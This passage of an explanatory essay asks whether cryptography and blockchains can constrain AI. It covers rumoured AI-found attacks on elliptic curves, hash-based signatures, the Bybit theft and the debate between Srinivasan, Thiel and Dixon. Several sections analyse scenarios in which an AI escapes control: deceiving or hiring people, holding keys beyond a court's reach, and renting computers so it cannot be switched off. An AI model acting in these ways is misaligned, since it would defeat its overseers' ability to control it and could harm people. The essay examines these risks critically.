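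Drake recommended a "bunker mode" in which holders move their money to addresses that have never made a payment. Such an address shows only a hash of the public key, so a thief has no key to attack until the owner spends. Spending reveals the key, but a Bitcoin payment usually goes through within an hour, before an attack that takes a week could finish. The owner has to send whatever is left to another fresh address.

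Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at Coinbase, replied that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of a break in elliptic curves. He argued that an AI's success at proving theorems doesn't show that problems people believed to be hard are easy. Lindell was right on the evidence then public. But the lack of published attacks couldn't reassure anyone who shared Drake's suspicion, because the AI companies might have found an attack and kept quiet.

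Vitalik Buterin took a position between the two. He advised against rushing to move funds but wanted the industry to rely less on cryptography that AI might break, according to Wise (2026), in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake*. Stone notes that Buterin has lost more money to botched attempts to move funds than to hackers. Stone also cites a report in The Block that Green shared Drake's concerns. In July, Green had explained that he thought public-key schemes were promising targets for AI because they depend on a handful of mathematical structures, and too few people have studied even the old ones to be sure that no good attack remains.

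By early December, US agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged organisations to change their cryptography because of an unpublished finding, though they said it was not an immediate and widespread threat. Chae (2026), in *비트코인 secp256k1 곡선, 펜 플롯 작품으로 재탄생*, reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the NSA's advice covered elliptic curves except two larger ones and left out RSA, an older scheme based on factoring. He inferred that someone had probably broken or badly weakened 256-bit curves, and that the attack was probably classical because it came from an AI company.

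Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, said Valsorda had very little basis for this, and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, said elliptic curves were still solid. A Bitcoin industry group pointed out that nobody had published a practical attack on Bitcoin's curve.

Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, relays an unconfirmed rumour that a new algorithm reduces the security of an *N*-bit curve from *N*/2 bits to *N*/3. Attacking a 256-bit curve would then take about 2^85 steps, or a little over a year on the computer imagined above. Cook estimates that the energy would cost $100 million, give or take a factor of ten. If so, the largest wallets would be worth attacking, but not Alice's. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026), Drake has told people with less than $10 million that they don't need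 to do anything for now, and he expects the danger to arrive in 2027 or 2028.

Lindell's "no evidence whatsoever" was a fair description in October and is harder to defend now. An official warning and a good deal of inference have appeared since, but nobody has published the algorithm or shown a key recovered with it.

### What would survive a break

The best defence of the hardness claim relies on hash functions in general rather than on any particular scheme. Hash functions scramble data thoroughly and are designed to avoid neat structure, so an attacker has little to exploit. AI Frontiers notes that there are many ways to scramble data and that it would be surprising if one trick broke them all.

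Hashes are enough to make signatures. In the simplest method, which Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s, Alice's wallet picks 256 pairs of random numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a message, the wallet computes the message's 256-bit hash and reveals one number from each pair, the first where the bit is 0 and the second where it is 1. To sign a different message, a forger would need numbers that the wallet has kept secret, and could get those only by reversing a hash. Each set of numbers can safely sign only one message, and the signature is about 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for ECDSA. Newer versions can sign many messages with one public key.

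Lindell objects that hash functions have historically broken more often than elliptic curves. Researchers did break MD5 and SHA-1, two widely used older designs, but they did it by finding pairs of inputs with the same hash, which is much easier than working backwards from a given hash. Quantum computers also help less with reversing a hash than with breaking elliptic curves. The best general quantum method, Grover's algorithm, would still need about 2^128 steps to reverse a 256-bit hash.

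People also need time to replace a broken scheme. HAWK is the encouraging case, because its flaw was found before anyone depended on it. Green thinks AI has become good at this work at the best possible moment, while the world is already changing its public-key cryptography. CIRG recommends combining two schemes based on different mathematics, so an attacker has to break both, and building systems that can switch schemes quickly. It also wants AI companies to publish which schemes resisted their attacks and how hard they tried, which would give cryptographers better evidence of hardness than they have now.

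But new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use, according to figures from the US standards institute NIST cited in AI Frontiers. The Ethereum Foundation is aiming for mid-2028, while Bitcoin's proposal was only a draft in October. About 6.26 million bitcoins, 31% of the supply, are at addresses whose public keys are already visible, Stone reports. The investor Haseeb Qureshi has suggested adding a hash-based backup signature in advance, which a network could switch on if ECDSA failed. That would help owners who prepare for it, but people who have lost their keys can't move their coins to safety, and a thief with a good enough algorithm could take the coins.

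Old signed records are easier to protect than old coins. If ECDSA broke, anyone could forge Maya's signature on a new picture of the flooded bridge. But her original signature has a Bitcoin timestamp from before the break, and the timestamp relies on hashes rather than ECDSA, so a forger still couldn't put his picture into an old block.

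## Whether keys and blockchains limit an AI's power

An AI that can't forge a signature might still get what it wants another way. Srinivasan thinks private keys would stop it, because an AI has to act through machines and people's keys would control those machines.

### The actuator argument

In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Srinivasan answered the fear that AI will kill everyone by asking, "where's the actuator?" An actuator is the part of a machine that moves something, such as a motor. He could think of only two ways for software to attack a person. It could persuade (he said "hypnotize") another human to do it, or control a drone or robot. He thought the first would look like a cult or a terrorist cell, which governments know how to handle. The second would be new, but he thought enough internet-connected robots were perhaps 5 to 15 years away. He expected that by then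 each robot would obey only whoever held its private key, so no AI could control them all at once.

In February 2026 he shortened this to "not your keys, not your bots" in a post on X, which Bitcoin.com covered in *Not Your Keys, Not Your Bots* (2026). The phrase adapts "not your keys, not your coins", an old warning against leaving crypto with an exchange.

Suppose Alice owns a delivery drone that stores her public key. Her computer sends it out by signing a message such as "command 418: fly to 12 Mill Lane". The drone checks the signature and checks that 418 is higher than the last number it accepted, so that it won't obey an old command that someone has recorded and sent again. It ignores any message that fails either check. If a million owners each have their own key, an AI that steals one key can command only that owner's drone.

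But the manufacturer probably has a key too. Makers of phones and cars send signed software updates to devices they have sold, and an update to Alice's drone could replace her public key with someone else's. An AI that stole the manufacturer's key could take over all million drones. The manufacturer could require each owner to approve updates, but then security fixes would reach careless owners late or never.

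Srinivasan wrote in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic* that killer AI "is already here, and it's called drones", and that every country is pursuing it. Keys can stop an enemy from taking over an army's drones, but they don't restrain the army itself or an AI that the army puts in charge.

His argument also depends on owners keeping their keys safe and accessible. He said hundreds of millions of people already do this with their crypto wallets, although many owners leave their coins with an exchange. This is harder with robots, because a busy fleet needs thousands of signed commands a day, so its key has to sit on a connected computer.

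### Displacement without an attack

Labenz replied that most of the species humans have driven to extinction died out because people took over their habitat, not because people hunted them. He thought AI might do something similar to humans. He cited a Google DeepMind study in which an AI diagnosed difficult cases better on its own than doctors did with its help, and an Nvidia project in which GPT-4 beat human experts at designing the rewards used to train robot hands. AI models can also exchange information as long lists of numbers that people can't easily read. Labenz worried that over some decades AIs could end up running most production among themselves and no longer need humans. He did not predict this, but he thought it was likely enough to take seriously.

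Srinivasan said he expected something like that, at least in the sense of "massive economic disruption". He compared it to the decline in American farm employment, from about 40% of workers in 1900 to very few now, and called it part of the "normal world".

The comparison is weak because factories and offices needed the people who left the farms, while Labenz was describing an economy with no similar jobs for displaced workers. Private keys could work perfectly while that economy developed. Each company would authorise its AI to do a little more because the AI did the job better, and companies that refused would lose business. The owners would still have their keys, but they might depend on the AIs for food and electricity and no longer know how to run things without them.

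### Getting past a lock without breaking it

However strong the mathematics, keys can fail much sooner than that if an attacker steals them, exploits a bug or tricks their owner. In *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier explains that adding one bit to a key takes the defender almost no effort and doubles the attacker's work. Software offers no such advantage, and a newly discovered bug can suddenly change which side is ahead. Schneier wrote in June 2026 that AI already had "a superhuman ability to find vulnerabilities in software", that a similar ability to fix them was probably coming, and that nobody knew which side would win.

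In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in ether, Ethereum's currency, from the crypto exchange Bybit without breaking any cryptography. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea, and the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains how it worked.

Bybit kept the money in an offline wallet, and several employees had to sign each transfer. They prepared transfers with a service from another company, Safe. The hackers tricked one of Safe's developers, took over his computer and stole temporary credentials for Safe's cloud account, which let them skip the extra login check. They worked during his normal hours so that nobody would notice. Then they changed the code behind Safe's web page, but only for certain Bybit wallets. On 21 February Bybit's employees saw what looked like a routine transfer on their screens, but the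 transfer they signed was a different one. All the signatures were valid, so Ethereum carried it out.

Requiring several signatures is supposed to prevent this. If a trick fools each signer with probability *p*, and the signers check independently, it fools all three of a group of three with probability *p*³. If *p* is one in a hundred, *p*³ is one in a million. But if all three rely on the same web page, whoever controls that page can fool them together, and the probability rises back to about one in a hundred.

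The Wilson Center recommends simulating a transfer before signing it, checking the raw data and delaying large withdrawals. Srinivasan suggests having AI attack the code until it is perfect. Both would help, though better code would not have stopped the developer from being tricked. Delays are also more practical for an exchange than for a drone, which has to react quickly to avoid a tree.

Bybit's employees moved $1.5 billion for the thieves while doing their ordinary jobs, and an AI could use people in the same way. The employees fit neither of Srinivasan's categories, since no one had radicalised them and they weren't robots.

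### An AI with keys of its own

An owner can also give an AI a key. Companies such as Catena and Skyfire use blockchains to let AI agents pay each other without a human approving each payment, according to a16z crypto's *AI x crypto crossovers*. The owner can keep some control by putting the money in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold funds. If the contract limits payments to $100 a day, the AI can't get around the limit by persuasion.

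A spending limit is one of the better examples of crypto constraining an AI because it works regardless of the AI's goals, but it works less well across many accounts. If 10,000 people, each with their own keys, let copies of the same model spend $100 a day, that one model decides how to spend up to $1 million a day.

Tomas Pueyo, responding to a reader's question about Srinivasan's argument in his newsletter, Uncharted Territories, pointed out that an AI with money can hire people. It could open a company online, employ remote workers and send designs to a factory in China, without any of those people needing to know what the work was for. He added that crypto is only as strong as the people holding it, and that it is "no barrier" if an AI can still deceive them.

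The mathematics that stops an AI from taking people's coins would also protect any coins the AI holds. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, but it can't make the Bitcoin network move coins without the right key. If an AI's key exists only inside sealed hardware, the police would have to seize the hardware or wait for the money to reach someone they can give orders to. The Wilson Center notes that investigators can freeze stolen crypto when thieves exchange it or cash it out, but have very little time to do so. Within a month of the Bybit theft, the hackers had converted about 86% of the stolen ether into bitcoin.

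A superhuman AI would still need a computer to run on, and the computer's owner could switch it off. Srinivasan has pointed out that even the Bitcoin network can't keep running without people to maintain it. But an AI with money could rent computers from several owners, and crypto would make its payments harder to block.

### Thiel's slogan

The political argument for crypto is older than Srinivasan's. In a debate with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman at Stanford on 31 January 2018, Thiel said, "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist," according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics*.

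crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman* sets out the reasoning. Anyone who can program can join a crypto project, or copy it and start a rival, and nobody can confiscate coins without the owner's key. AI needs a lot of data, which favours large organisations such as Google. It could also help a state plan an economy from the centre, for example by predicting the potato harvest. Thiel said the Chinese Communist Party hates crypto and loves AI. Hoffman accepted the contrast but described crypto as "anarchy" and AI as "the rule of law". His version makes central control sound more attractive, and after a theft like Bybit's many people would want someone to have the power to reverse a payment.

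Thiel has repeated the slogan with qualifications. In a 2019 talk, transcribed in Mind Matters' *COSM Speaker Peter Thiel*, he said that people in 1969 had expected giant central computers, people in 1999 had expected the internet to decentralise power, and people in 2019 expected centralisation again. He bet on a swing back towards decentralisation. But Thiel, who told the audience that he sat on Facebook's board, also said that the most likely alternative to Silicon Valley was Chinese technology companies, which were even more centralised, rather than "crypto anarchist decentralization". In *Peter Thiel On The Rise Of The Machines*, a 2023 interview with the radio host Hugh Hewitt, he said that technology is partly neutral and its effects depend on how people use it, but that AI leans towards central control.

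Thiel's own career is a reason to doubt that a technology's design determines who benefits from it. He says in Mind Matters (2021) that he started PayPal to free money from central banks, but that electronic payments ended up making it easier for governments to track people, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He called Bitcoin "the real thing". He sounded less sure at the Aspen Ideas Festival in 2024, where he said he still held some bitcoin but doubted that the price would rise dramatically, according to The Block's *Peter Thiel continues holding Bitcoin despite reservations*. He also said that people at the FBI had told him they would rather criminals used bitcoin than cash, which suggested to him that bitcoin hadn't quite worked as intended.

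### Blockchains as a counterweight

Dixon argues that in the 1990s a musician could sell songs from her own website and keep the money. He told Conversations with Tyler that YouTube now keeps about half of what its videos earn and Spotify about 30%. In his account, such companies won partly because a service becomes more useful as more people join it, and partly because they had investors' money to pay for hosting, which open standards with no company behind them could not match. He expects AI to make this worse.

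Dixon thinks a smart contract could hold a fund that pays for hosting, as YouTube's investors did, and charge a low fee without an intermediary taking a large cut. The economist Tyler Cowen, who was interviewing him, objected that YouTube had become much better than what it replaced and that a company with monopoly profits has more to spend on improvements. He added that nobody had recommended a new decentralised service to him in at least five years. Dixon conceded that it may be too late to displace the big social networks. He pointed instead to stablecoins, which are tokens that a company backs with dollars or similar assets, and said they had handled $3.5 trillion of transactions in the previous month. But the main stablecoins are a poor example of doing without intermediaries, because they still depend on a company that holds the assets and can freeze tokens.

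a16z crypto's more recent proposals are about AI itself. *AI x crypto crossovers* suggests automatic payments to websites whose material an AI uses, and identities that an agent can take from one platform to another. It admits that some uses may be decades away. a16z crypto's *AI needs crypto*, from early 2026, is more confident and says that blockchains "are not optional infrastructure". It relies largely on proof of personhood and on payments too small and frequent for ordinary banks. These ideas might help websites and small developers make a living, but they would not change who can afford to build the strongest models.

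Another proposal in *AI x crypto crossovers* might limit an AI's power. People would pool spare chips, including those in gaming PCs, to train and run AI. The main obstacle is the time needed to send updates between the chips. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending an update of that size takes about four and a half hours over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, but four seconds over a 400-gigabit link in a data centre, and ordinary training needs many thousands of updates. Researchers have reduced the problem by compressing updates and sending them less often, but companies with large data centres still have a big advantage.

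### Many gods, few landlords

Srinivasan doubts that AI is concentrating power. He describes a polytheistic world in which each country, company or community has its own AI "god", and none is strong enough to rule the others. He expects blockchains to supply property and contract rules that apply across borders, to AIs as well as people. He has no confidence in the US government to supply such rules.

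The evidence on models mostly supports Srinivasan. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, but a four-month lead does not give the developers of closed models much of a monopoly.

The evidence on computers supports Thiel and Dixon. The research group Epoch AI estimates, from incomplete data on chip sales, that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all the computing capacity they use from their cloud partners, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The leading labs don't yet use most of the world's AI chips, but Epoch AI thinks their share could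 grow much larger within a few years.

Which measure matters more depends on what people do with the models. A small company that wants help with its accounts can download a good one. But if power comes from running a million copies at once, the download is of little use without the chips, and control of those is more concentrated than before. Srinivasan told The Cognitive Revolution that "if everybody has 1, then nobody has an advantage", but he overlooks that some can run more copies than others.

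Srinivasan also assumes that a balance of power would be safe. Labenz asked whether anyone would want to send a kit for engineering viruses to every home, since one bad user could do enormous harm however many good users there were. Srinivasan agreed that the failure of one approach doesn't make its opposite good, but said relying on the American and Chinese governments was an extremely bad option. His objection to those governments may be a reason to look for other institutions, but it doesn't explain how a balance of power would stop the bad user.

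Blockchains have had little to do with the spread of open-weight models or the concentration of chips in big cloud companies. The models spread because companies publish them, and the cloud companies own so many chips because they can pay for them. AI may already be spreading power out, as Srinivasan argues, but if so, it is doing this largely without crypto. If Thiel and Dixon are right, blockchains would need to change who controls data centres, which they haven't done so far.

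### Who controls the blockchains

Crypto has its own concentration of power. Bitcoin miners join pools to share their rewards, and the pool's operator usually chooses which payments go into a block. In 2024 two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, often produced more than half of all new blocks between them. They could have worked together to delay payments or reverse recent ones, though they couldn't have spent anyone's coins without the owner's key. Miners can leave a pool that misbehaves, and many left GHash.io after it briefly reached half of the network's computing power in 2014.

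On Ethereum, influence over new blocks depends on how much ether someone has deposited, or "staked". Anyone with more than a third of all staked ether can stop the network from finalising payments. Lido, a service that stakes for other people, had almost a third in 2023. Its share has since fallen, and it was never quite a single party because it divides the work among dozens of operators.

Ownership of the coins is uneven too. The economists Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar estimated that about 10,000 investors held 5 million bitcoins at the end of 2020, more than a quarter of the supply. Owning bitcoin doesn't give anyone a vote on the network's rules, but many other crypto projects give votes to holders of their tokens. In 2023 a16z cast 15 million votes against a plan for expanding Uniswap, a crypto exchange run by smart contracts. a16z lost, but few ordinary users could have cast even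 15,000 votes. An AI that earned or stole enough tokens could vote as well, and the contract that counts the votes couldn't distinguish it from a human investor.
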